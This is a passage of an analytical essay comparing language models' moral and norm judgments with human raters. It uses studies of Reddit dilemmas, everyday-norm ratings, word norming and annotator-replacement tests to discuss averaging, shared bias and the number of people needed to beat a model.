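If some disagreement is conviction, it may matter whether a model can reproduce the range of people's views as well as the average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had given 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. The study put each dilemma to a model once for every human verdict, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from each. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 0.30.

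Averaged over all dilemmas, the gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. A "council" that mixed answers from different models did best, with 0.22. When people nearly all agreed, the models were close to them. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, even when people were divided. (They included GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, which are old by now.)

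Part of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap equal to the minority's share, which is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The consistency that produces this gap would also earn the model a perfect score, and help it outscore individuals, on a test that used the majority's verdict as the answer key.

Chance explains less of the gap, since two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average, far less than 0.34. A better explanation is that asking one model 32 times resembles asking one person 32 times. The model's answers vary only as one person's would from one occasion to the next, whereas much of the variation among 32 people comes from stable differences between them. This would also explain why the council of different models did best.

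The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common values made up 82% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The human verdicts are also limited because they come from a single English-language forum, whose members choose which posts to answer and can read one another's comments first. The researchers did not ask anyone for a second verdict, so some evenly split dilemmas may have had undecided commenters instead of two opposing camps.

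The researchers' attempts to close the gap give some indication of what divided people. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a randomly chosen age and gender left the gap at about 0.28. This fits the punitive-damages study, where demographic groups had nearly identical averages and most of the variation was within groups. Giving the model a different set of values each time, sampled according to how often people had cited them on similar topics, worked much better. It reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

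The improvement seems to have depended on the specific values sampled, and not only on the variety that any random instruction might add to a model's verdicts. When Russo and colleagues sampled in the same way from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, the gap didn't shrink. This suggests that many of the people who disagreed about these dilemmas were giving weight to different things.

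## Models and people estimating everyday norms

A model that gives nearly the same verdict every time reproduces the range of people's opinions poorly, but this doesn't lower its score on a test that measures only how well it estimates the average. Strimling and colleagues used such a test in their study of everyday norms. They recruited the study's 555 participants in January 2023 through the survey platform Prolific, aiming for a balance of gender, age, politics and education.

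### Four models against 555 people

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August. Participants answered in whole numbers from 0 to 9, while the models could use two decimals, so the researchers also rescored the models' answers after rounding them.

| Model | MAE | MAE, rounded | People beaten | People beaten, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
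| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Rounding moves an answer by about a quarter of a point on average, but it moves some answers towards the target and others away, so the MAE rose by less than a tenth of a point. This put two people ahead of GPT-4.5 and raised the number ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 from 11 to 22. The rounded figures are the fairer comparison. The study's abstract gives GPT-4.5's rank for unrounded answers but the other models' ranks for rounded ones, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look slightly larger than it was.

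Each person's score came from 50 scenarios and each model's from all 555, so a person who got easy scenarios could have had an advantage. Comparing each person with each model on that person's own 50 scenarios hardly changed the results.

GPT-5 came third by MAE, but its answers correlated most strongly with the human averages, accounting for 91% of their variance, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. A correlation ignores differences in level and spread, so GPT-5 may have judged the scenarios' relative positions slightly better than GPT-4.5 did while using the scale less accurately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that, in a later survey of 90 societies, GPT-5's estimates for a typical society were about 1.6 times as spread out as people's average ratings.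 If GPT-5 also exaggerated the contrasts between the American scenarios, moving all its answers towards the middle of the scale would have reduced its error without changing the correlation.

Claude Sonnet 4's answers clustered at a few values, such as 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85, and the researchers think this may limit how well it can capture small differences between norms. But most neighbouring values they list are about a point apart, so the clustering alone should reduce accuracy little more than rounding to whole numbers does.

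Newer models have replaced all four, but they don't necessarily do better on this test. GPT-5, for example, had a larger error. The high ranks also don't hold in every country, since the four models in the 90-society study beat between 46% and 82% of respondents on average.

### Giving an opinion and predicting the average

The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own and could lose points for an opinion they knew to be unusual. Strimling and colleagues' main defence is that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared norm. The researchers support this partly with work on *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. They cite it as evidence that people constantly try to infer what others think. People do, but the same work also shows that private views can differ from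 beliefs about others' views, and the defence holds only if the two are nearly the same.

Strimling and colleagues also suggest that a rating mixes an intuitive reaction with a deliberate estimate of the consensus, and that the models' prompt may isolate the estimate. This is plausible, but it implies that the models had an easier task, since they were not asked for their own reactions. Strimling and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and propose giving people and models the same prediction task. They also say their test measures how well a model extracts a collective signal from its training data, which they distinguish from human-like social understanding.

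In the traffic study *Goodness behind a wheel*, participants rated a driver's conduct from 1 to 10 twice, once for how acceptable it was to them personally and once for how acceptable it was to society. In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists judged short stories or video clips, such as one about a parent rushing a child to school. Their two ratings correlated above 0.88, so the researchers averaged them.

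In the second experiment, 146 students watched simulations on a 360-degree screen, and the researchers kept the ratings separate. The average rating was 5.69 for the students' personal views and 5.18 for society's. The gap was half a point when the simulation portrayed the driver as a good person (7.08 against 6.58) and almost nothing when it portrayed a bad one (3.81 against 3.75). The study also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.35 between the two kinds of rating, but this appears to be the share of variance that comes from differences between participants, so it doesn't measure how closely each student's two answers agreed.

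The ethicists' answers fit the defence better than the students' do, but even a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a constant gap. The students' gap could exist because society really is stricter than they are, or because they share a mistaken belief about what other people think. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody checked the ratings for society against a survey of society.

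A shared mistake of this kind would matter because averaging doesn't remove it. If k randomly chosen people give their own ratings, the average has an expected squared error of σ²/k against the population mean. If they estimate the mean instead, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/k

where b is the mistake they share and s² is the variance of their estimates. Suppose that σ² is 4, s² is 2 and b is 0.5. One person's estimate then has an expected squared error of 2.25, much better than the 4 for one person's own rating. With eight people the two methods tie at 0.5, and with more than eight it is better to ask people for their own views. The best question to ask therefore depends on whether we want an accurate individual or an accurate crowd.

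### Asking people to predict the average too

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) reports the comparison that the same four researchers had proposed earlier. They collected estimates of American norms from 320 people and six language models, using the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person.

This test is fairer because it doesn't penalise people for unusual opinions, as long as they know how unusual those opinions are. Häggström's remark that the game is rigged in favour of humans also fits this version better, since people can use their own reactions as a clue without reporting them as the answer. So the models' lead in the first study can't have come entirely from asking people a different question.

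People's individual estimates were much worse than the models'. Even when asked for a population average, people often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong. The average can be 9, the top of the scale, only if every respondent answers 9, so an estimate at the end of the scale is nearly always too extreme. Some participants may have been answering a simpler question, such as whether the behaviour is acceptable.

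If so, people's estimates of the norm would really be their own opinions, so the two would be similar and the mismatch in the first study would matter less. Strimling and colleagues gave a different reason, arguing that people's opinions are really estimates of the norm.

Extreme answers could also help explain why averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate. Suppose the true average for a scenario is 6.3, and 70% of people estimate 9 while 30% estimate 0. Everyone is off by at least 2.7 points, but the average of their estimates is exactly 6.3. Each person reports only which side they are on, but the average reflects the share of people on each side.

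Averaging the models' estimates did little to improve accuracy. The 2026 study attributes this to systematic errors, which were similar across repeated runs of the same model and even across different models. People's errors were idiosyncratic, so averaging tended to cancel them out.

The earlier formula B² + σ²/k describes this contrast well. Predicting an average rating has a correct answer, so the external standard T exists here and equals the population mean μ, and the objection that evaluative judgments have no true value doesn't apply. B is now the error that a group of estimators shares, and σ² is their variance around their own average. Averaging reduces the variance term but not B². Evidently, σ² made up most of a typical person's squared error, while B² made up a much larger share of a typical model's.

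### Mistakes that the models share

In their 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues had already calculated the correlation between each pair of models' signed errors over all 555 scenarios. The correlations ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A positive correlation means that when one model rates a behaviour as more acceptable than people do, the other tends to do so as well.

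All four models misjudged two scenarios at the movies in this way:

| | Kissing at the movies | Mumbling at the movies |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 4.57 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7.41 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 | 7.53 | 1.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.75 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.11 | 1.04 |
| Average of the models | 6.95 | 1.37 |

The models' average is still 2.4 points too high for kissing and 2.6 points too low for mumbling. Sampling error in people's ratings can't explain misses this large, since no average in the survey had a standard error above 0.53.

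The researchers suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show how it annoys people in nearby seats. They also suggest that the word "mumbling" usually has negative associations, even though speaking quietly is the most considerate way to talk during a film. They call these explanations speculative, but both would account for the models' agreement, because models that learn from similar text would pick up the same misleading associations.

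Other mistakes were specific to one model. GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 4.70 points too low. The other three models rated it slightly too high, so averaging all four would leave an error of about 0.7. Across GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, however, the three newer models erred in the same direction as it did in 24 of 30 cases.

The average of the six pairwise correlations is 0.49. If the models' errors vary by the same amount, the earlier formula for raters who are not independent gives the fraction of one model's error variance that remains in the average of k models:

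1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × 0.49

For four models this is 0.62, compared with 0.25 if their errors were independent. The typical distance from people's averages depends on the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about a fifth. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the fraction below 0.49. (These figures leave out any tendency of all the models to rate too high or too low across the board, which a correlation doesn't register.)

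A small part of the correlation comes from sampling error in the survey averages, because every model is scored against the same averages. If the forty people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, all four models would appear too lenient on it. The typical sampling variance is 0.32² = 0.10, and the model error variance is roughly 0.7 to 1.2 (as implied by the MAEs if the errors are normally distributed). At these values, sampling error would produce a correlation of about 0.1 between models that had no mistakes in common. The measured correlations are much higher, so most of the correlation must come from the models.

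### Combining people and models

People and models also made different errors from each other in the 2026 study, and hybrid groups containing both substantially outperformed groups of only people or only models. The reason is the same as for averaging two people. If the people's average has an expected squared error of P, the models' average has one of M, and the two errors are unrelated, then giving the two averages equal weight produces an expected squared error of

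(P + M)/4

The hybrid is better than the models alone when P is less than 3M, and better than the people alone when M is less than 3P.

An invented example shows how group size matters. Suppose people have a B² of 0.2 and a σ² of 3.8, so one person's expected squared error is 4. The models have a B² of 0.5 and a σ² of 0.5, so one model's expected squared error is 1. In the last column, half the judges are people and half are models.

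| Judges | Only people | Only models | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

With two judges, the hybrid does worse than a pair of models because one person's noisy estimate counts for half of the result. Giving the model 80% of the weight would lower the hybrid's error from 1.25 to 0.80. With ten judges, five people and five models do better than ten people or ten models, although a typical person in this example is much less accurate than a typical model. Removing some of the models loses little because their errors are so similar, and the people who replace them make different errors that can offset those of the remaining models.

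A judge who does badly alone can still improve a group's average if their errors differ from the others', so ranking individuals by accuracy is a poor way to decide whom to include. For the same reason, one of Douven's methods for combining forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors had little in common with the others'.

The hybrids are better at predicting what people think, but a comparison with average ratings can't show whether they would give better moral advice.

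### Models that disagreed about Reddit posts

Models don't always make the same mistakes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 Reddit posts similar to the dilemmas Russo and colleagues used. The models chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post doesn't contain enough information. The researchers took the highest-scoring comment's verdict as the community's judgment. They also collected 476,183 comments containing verdicts, which show how divided the community was.

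In one post, a person refused to buy emergency contraception for their sister, who was too anxious to ask a shop assistant for it. The top commenter blamed the poster because the errand was urgent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave the same verdict. The verdicts from Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 favored the poster, those from GPT-4 and Mistral assigned no blame, and Gemma's assigned blame to both siblings. The researchers chose this example partly because it produced so many different verdicts.

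Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 agreed most with the community, but its alpha was only 0.34. GPT-3.5 had an alpha of 0.13 with Claude Haiku and 0.14 with PaLM 2, while Llama 2 and Mistral agreed with the other models less often than expected by chance.

Random variation doesn't explain most of this disagreement, since GPT-4 and Claude Haiku largely repeated their verdicts when asked again (alphas of 0.85 and 0.89). The models had different persistent biases. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, compared with 17% for the community, which resembles the difference between a generally harsh person and a generally lenient one. In 86% of cases, Mistral gave one of the three verdicts that the community rarely used. The forum's label for someone at fault is a vulgar insult, and Mistral's verdicts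 seem to reflect whether anybody literally deserved it.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then treated the seven models as a panel. The more models judged a poster not at fault, the larger the share of commenters who had agreed, and the same was true of verdicts blaming the poster. The share rose most steeply between three and five votes. At least for the larger models, the more consistently a single model gave a verdict when asked repeatedly, the more commenters tended to have given it too. They conclude that a group of models can approximate the community's consensus even though the models disagree with one another.

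The evidence for that conclusion is a trend, which shows that the number of votes carries information about what commenters thought. Without an error score, it doesn't show that the panel predicted the community's verdict better than GPT-4 did alone. A few informative models could produce the trend by themselves, because a model that blames nearly every poster adds almost the same vote to every case. The community also cleared the poster in 76% of cases, so a judge who always did so would match its verdict that often.

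Averaging helps when each judge has some tendency to be right and the judges make different errors. Disagreement alone doesn't make their combined answer accurate. If a hundred people each chose an answer by tossing a coin, they would often disagree, but their majority vote would be no more accurate than a single toss.

The models in the Reddit study erred in different ways, partly because of how they used the labels. They were also a mixed group, including several small models already outdated when the study appeared. The everyday-norms studies used leading models and asked all of them for the same kind of number. Those models followed people's averages closely, so they had less individual error for averaging to remove, and more of their remaining error was shared.

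The gap that Russo and colleagues calculated is a better measure of what combining models can achieve on Reddit dilemmas. It was only slightly smaller for their council of different models than for the best GPT models.

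## How much of the score the arithmetic explains

The arithmetic of averaging explains why so few participants in the everyday-norms study came as close to the average ratings as the models did, but not how the models became able to predict people's judgments.

A set of answers that matched the 555 average ratings would score better than every participant's, because people's own ratings scatter around the averages. Those answers would get the same rank whether they were copied from a survey report, guessed by luck or learned from a lifetime of observing Americans in everyday situations. We can therefore infer from a high rank that a judge's ratings are close to the average, but not how the judge arrived at them.

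### A series of human baselines

Whether a model is "better than people" depends on which human answer it is compared with. In the invented survey that separated the parts of individual variance, the level variance was 1 and the pattern and occasion variances were 1.5 each, so one person's rating has an expected squared error of 4. The table compares that rating with five alternatives, on the assumption that people typically stretch or compress the scale by about 25%, which accounts for 0.25 of the pattern variance. The figure for guessing the average comes from the earlier example.

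| Human baseline | What it removes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | Nothing | 4 |
| The same person's average over many occasions | Occasion variance | 2.5 |
| One rating, corrected for harshness and scale use | Level variance and a little pattern variance | 2.75 |
| The same person's guess of the average | Opinions the person knows to be unusual | 2.25 |
| The mean of six people's ratings | Five sixths of every part | 0.67 |
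| The mean of a second sample of 400 people | Nearly everything | 0.01 |

A model with a squared error of 3 does better than the first baseline and worse than all the others. It is steadier than a person answering on a single day, but no closer to the population mean than the average of that person's answers over many attempts.

Each participant in Strimling and colleagues' study rated 50 scenarios, so a researcher could correct for harshness without recruiting new participants. The researcher would take 49 of a person's ratings, calculate their average difference from the reference means, and subtract it from the fiftieth rating. Fitting a slope as well as a shift would also correct for scale use. The models should get the same correction, because GPT-5 also seems to have used the scale differently from people.

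In the 2026 follow-up to the everyday-norms study, people guessed the average, which removes a part of the error that no correction for harshness can remove. The models still did better than the average person in that study.

The last baseline is how closely two large samples of people agree with each other, which is the ceiling for the model's score. If the model agrees with either sample that closely, the data contain nothing more for it to get right. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend a similar check to researchers who want models to rate words. They compare the model's correlation with human ratings to the correlation between different sets of human ratings, and treat a match as a sign that one model rating could replace one person's.

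That conclusion depends on what the sets contain. In the invented survey, with an item variance of 4, the ratings of two individuals correlate at about 0.57, while the means of two forty-person panels correlate at about 0.98. A model that reaches 0.57 could stand in for one person, but one that reaches 0.98 is as good as a second panel. If a study reports only "human agreement", the figure could be either correlation.

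### The number needed to beat

The mean of several people's ratings is the most useful of these baselines because the size of the group can vary. The *number needed to beat* is how many people's ratings we must average before their mean is closer to the reference than the model is. If the model's mean squared error is M, a group of k independent people beats it when

B² + σ²/k < M

Solving for k gives

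k > σ²/(M − B²)

When the population mean is the answer key, B is zero and a group has a lower expected error than the model if k > σ²/M. If σ² is 4 and the model's error M is 0.7, six people are enough. When the answer key is something else, B may be larger than zero, and if B² is at least as large as M, no group is big enough to have a lower expected error than the model.

*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) introduced the number needed to beat and measured it for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Trott used published average ratings of English words as the answer key and recruited new American participants to rate the same words, in lists of about 50 to 84 items. For each list, Trott formed groups of participants of every possible size, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated those averages with the published ones. The number needed to beat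 was the smallest group size at which the groups' correlations were significantly higher than GPT-4's.

The new participants were scored against published averages that they had not contributed to, so none of them had moved those averages towards their own ratings. Trott also excluded people whose ratings had almost no relation to the published ones, so that careless raters wouldn't make GPT-4 look better by comparison.

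| What people rated | GPT-4's correlation | Average person's correlation | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness: is the *lamb* in "marinated lamb" related to the one in "friendly lamb"? | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness: how concrete is the *bow* of a ship? | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity: how much does a word sound like what it means? | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence: how positive or negative is a word? | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

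On concreteness, GPT-4 beat about 70% of the participants, but the average of any three participants would typically beat GPT-4. The participants were scored by correlation, which ignores harshness, so their position was roughly that of the third baseline in the earlier table. GPT-4 might have outranked more of them under a score that counts harshness, such as squared error.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer for concreteness. If one person's correlation with the averages is 0.67, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.79 for the mean of two people and 0.84 for the mean of three, so three is the smallest group to exceed GPT-4's 0.80. The formula also gives the right answer for relatedness. For valence, it predicts that about three people would be enough, but Trott needed eleven.

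One possible reason is that the new participants' valence ratings differed from the published ones in the same ways. Averaging can't remove shared differences, which act like a B above zero. The figure of eleven is also unreliable. After exclusions, 142 people had rated valence in 17 lists, about eight per list, so only lists with unusually many raters had groups of eleven.

The answer also depends on the type of correlation. Trott's main results use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the items, whereas Pearson's compares the values themselves. Switching to Pearson's lowers the group size needed for relatedness from two to one and doesn't change it for concreteness. For valence, no group size beat GPT-4 with Pearson's. Even with Spearman's, the group size needed for iconicity is five if the test uses the ratio of the two correlations and eight if it uses the difference.

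The significance tests probably make these numbers look more certain than they are, because they treat every group as a separate observation even though the groups are drawn from the same people. Ten people can form 120 different groups of three.

The number needed to beat also helps decide how much weight to give a model in a combined estimate. If a model is as accurate as the mean of five people and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the best combination counts its answer as five people's answers, and a group of ten people plus the model is as accurate as fifteen people. This fits Trott's results, in which giving GPT-4 half of the total weight worked best with small groups of people, but counting it as one more participant worked better with larger groups.

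### How many people a model is worth on everyday norms

Strimling and colleagues did not report a number needed to beat, but their figures allow an estimate. The individual variance in a typical scenario was about 4.1, so the standard deviation σ was about 2.0. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute distance from the centre is about 0.80 of the standard deviation. The average person's MAE should therefore be about 1.6, and the MAE of k people's mean about 1.6/√k. GPT-4.5's MAE was 0.68. Setting the two equal gives

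k ≈ (1.61/0.68)² ≈ 5.6

This ignores the sampling error in the reference means. If the k people come from outside the forty raters, that error adds to their measured error as well as the model's, and k rises to 6.6. If they are among the forty, their own ratings move the reference means closer to their average, and k falls to 4.9. GPT-4.5's estimates were therefore about as accurate as the average of five to seven people's ratings.

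| Model | MAE | People beaten | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 4.9 to 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 4.1 to 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 3.2 to 3.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 outscored 98% of the participants, but by this estimate the average of four randomly chosen participants' ratings would have beaten it. None of the four would have to be good at the task. Rounding GPT-4.5's answers to whole numbers, as participants had to do, lowers the number of people whose average would match it to between four and five.

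Averaging k people removes 1 − 1/k of the individual variance σ², which is 80% for five people and 86% for seven. GPT-4.5's lead over the average participant is therefore about as large as the gain from removing at least 80% of that variance. Its remaining error, roughly 15 to 20% of σ², comes from misjudging what Americans think.

The percentile rises so quickly with group size that it hides how small these groups are. Under the simplest of the earlier assumptions, where everyone is equally typical and deviations are independent, the mean of two people would outscore about 99% of individuals on 50 items. If half of σ² is level variance, a pair would still outscore about 84% on a very long test. Beyond that point, the percentile barely changes between two people and twenty, while the number needed to beat keeps rising.

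As with majority votes, the rank also depends on how much people disagree. If Americans had the same average opinions but a σ of 0.85 instead of 2.0, the average participant's MAE would be about 0.68, and GPT-4.5 would rank near the middle with the same answers.

The calculation uses the median standard error, 0.32, for every scenario, but an MAE depends on the mean of the standard errors. If that mean were 0.29, the central figure would fall from 5.6 to 4.6. The calculation also assumes normality, which matters less. Individual ratings on a bounded scale are often far from normal, but the calculation compares the model with the mean of half a dozen ratings, which is much closer to normal.

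People also differed in how typical they were. If everyone were equally typical and each person's deviations were independent, MAEs over 50 scenarios would cluster around 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and practically nobody would score below 0.87, but 11 participants did. Some of them may have received easy scenarios, but others were presumably much closer to average opinion than most people. So one very typical person could match Claude Sonnet 4, although it would take about four people chosen at random to do the same.

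### How a model might come to know the average

The estimate of five to seven people doesn't show where GPT-4.5's knowledge came from. Caution alone can't explain that knowledge, since giving the same answer every time would probably score worse than the average participant.

Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' knowledge to statistical learning from text, and suggest that language contains more cultural knowledge than many theories assume. The average ratings could also have been in the training data, since the survey dates from January 2023 and Eriksson and colleagues published on it the same year. But GPT-4.5 is unlikely to have simply recalled them, because it made large errors on items such as reading in church.

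Conde and colleagues treat such contamination as a serious risk for word ratings and recommend testing models on newly collected human data. They also describe deliberately teaching a model human ratings through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. In their case study of how familiar English words are, fine-tuning raised the model's correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. It would take more people to beat a fine-tuned model, and its rank would rise for the same arithmetical reason as any other judge's, though it would have learned the answers in a different way.

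### Experts who pool their guesses

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked people and models to predict how strongly agreement with one personality statement correlates with agreement with another. They used 249 pairs of statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". The true values came from a large survey, not from the participants' own opinions.

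The researchers recruited 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, who typically judged 30 pairs of statements each. They compared these judgments with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap, a specialised neural network trained on nearly a million other pairs.

| Judge | Average absolute error | Experts beaten | Correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
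| One lay person | 0.29 | – | 0.68 |
| One expert | 0.20 | – | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 95% | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 100% | 0.91 |

(The two general models' correlations are for the median of three runs, which were nearly identical.)

Schoenegger and colleagues then took the median of the experts' predictions for each pair. These medians had a correlation of 0.90 with the true values, well above that of both general language models and about equal to PersonalityMap's. Their error was significantly smaller than GPT-4o's and not significantly different from Claude 3 Opus's. The researchers think this is mainly because individual errors cancel in the human groups, whereas a model's repeated answers contain little noise to cancel.

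Two or three experts would probably be enough to match GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. If the experts' correlation rises from 0.70 for one person to 0.90 for a large group, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.78 for two experts, level with GPT-4o, and about 0.82 for three, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus. These estimates are rough because the formula applies to means and the study used medians.

The lay people were scored against an answer key that was independent of the group. Their median had a correlation of 0.88, higher than either language model's, but its error was still significantly larger than Claude 3 Opus's. Lay people were good at judging which pairs had stronger relationships but poor at judging how strong those relationships were. In particular, they tended to overstate positive correlations, and because many of them made this mistake, taking the median did not remove it.

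A modest group of lay people beats Claude 3 Opus on correlation, but possibly no number of them would beat it on absolute error. This can't happen in the everyday-norms study, where the correct answer is the population's average, so a large enough sample of that population must beat any imperfect model.

### Comparing the model with one annotator at a time

Another way to compare a model with individuals is to let it compete with each of them in turn. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for researchers who want to replace human annotators with a model. It has four steps:

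1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare the model's answer and the annotator's answer with the answers of everyone else. Whichever agrees better wins the item, and a tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the model's success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's success rate minus an allowance for the cost of hiring people.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

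The average of the model's success rates, called the *advantage probability*, is easy to misread because a tie counts as a success for both the model and the annotator. If they tie on half of the items and split the rest evenly, each has a success rate of 75%, although neither is better. GPT-4o had an advantage probability of 0.77 on a collection of chatbot conversations that three experts compared, but it did not win against any of the experts.

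Passing doesn't mean that the model is better either, because the test subtracts an allowance from the human's success rate before comparing the two. The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts. Suppose a model wins 30% of items outright, loses 45% and ties with an expert on 25%. Ties count as successes for both, so the model's success rate is 55% and the expert's is 70%. With enough items the model would still pass, because 55% is above 50%, the expert's rate minus the allowance. The allowance makes sense for deciding whether to hire another annotator, but Calderon and colleagues recommend setting it to zero when the question is whether models outperform people.

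They also prove that, when the score is squared distance, a judge who always gives the mean of all the annotators' ratings would have a perfect advantage probability. Suppose three people rate an item 4, 6 and 8, so the mean is 6. If we leave out the person who said 8, the other two average 5. The overall mean is 1 away from that average, and the left-out person's rating is 3 away. With m annotators, the overall mean's distance from the others' average is always 1/m of the left-out person's distance, so the mean can tie with that person but never do worse. For yes-or-no labels, the majority vote has the same property.

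A perfect score on this test therefore requires only averaging the annotators' answers. A spreadsheet that does this matches or beats every annotator on every item.

Some of the results also depend on how unevenly the annotators used the scale. In one collection, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles, and gave the top score of 5 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral also gave mostly 5s, and had an advantage probability of 0.87. Other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and had probabilities around 0.45. But the small model's ratings over the whole collection had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, so it probably wasn't good at telling better summaries from worse ones.

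### A panel with one member replaced

Calderon and colleagues' test needs the same people to label many items, which is rare in large collections of moral judgments. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. The model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than about 10%.

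The study covered 18 models and 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-collection combinations. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Results varied more with the task than with the model. All models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on how persuasive a text is.

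One of the collections, Scruples, consists of moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes. Panels of three people had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. Alpha rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person, but fell to 0.35 with GPT-5.6 Luna and to 0.08 with a small Llama model. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model. If a panel's agreement is roughly the average over its pairs, Gemini's agreement with a randomly chosen person was about 0.49, higher than the 0.38 between two people.

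A judge who stays close to the majority verdict should have this advantage. Omar and colleagues could check whether passing also meant being right for photographs of objects, because those have correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The anecdotes have no correct labels, so the same check isn't possible for them.

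They also propose a stricter version of the test for studies of disagreement among people. In that version, a model fails if it makes the panel agree much more than people do, because that hides how much people's judgments vary.

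## What averaging leaves in place

Averaging verdicts on a moral anecdote removes individual variance but leaves the shared bias B. The verdicts contain no information about the size of B, so collecting more of them doesn't produce a correct label for the anecdote.

### Why ratings can't reveal a shared bias

If there is a correct answer, μ equals T + B, and the earlier rating model becomes

x = T + B + L + P + O

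T and B affect the rating only through their sum. Suppose that people's ratings of how acceptable some behaviour is average 6, on a scale from 0 to 9:

| Population | Correct answer | Shared bias | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Too lenient | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| Too strict | 9 | −3 | 6 |

If people scatter around 6 in the same way in all three populations, a survey would produce the same data in each. Asking a million people would estimate the 6 more precisely, and asking them again next week would separate pattern noise from occasion noise, but neither would show which row is correct. Statisticians call a quantity like B *unidentifiable* because different values of it predict exactly the same data. The bias can also differ from item to item, so a population might be too lenient about lying and too strict about swearing, and its ratings would not reveal either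 error.

Close agreement suggests that B is small only if we make an additional assumption, such as that people respond to the truth more strongly than to anything else they have in common. We can't test that assumption with the ratings.

### How the ranking can change

So far the sign of a model's tracking error d has not mattered. Now let d be positive when the model's answer is above the population mean and negative when it is below. The model's distance from the external standard is then B + d, and its squared error is

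(B + d)² = B² + 2Bd + d²

The average person's is B² + σ². Since B² appears in both, the model wins if

d² + 2Bd < σ²

Against the population mean, the condition was only d² < σ². The additional term, 2Bd, is positive when the model departs from the mean in the same direction as the mean departs from the truth. With a shared bias of 1 and an individual variance of 2, the squared errors are:

| Model's answer | Model, against the mean | Average person, against the mean | Model, against the standard | Average person, against the standard |
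|---|---|---|---|---|
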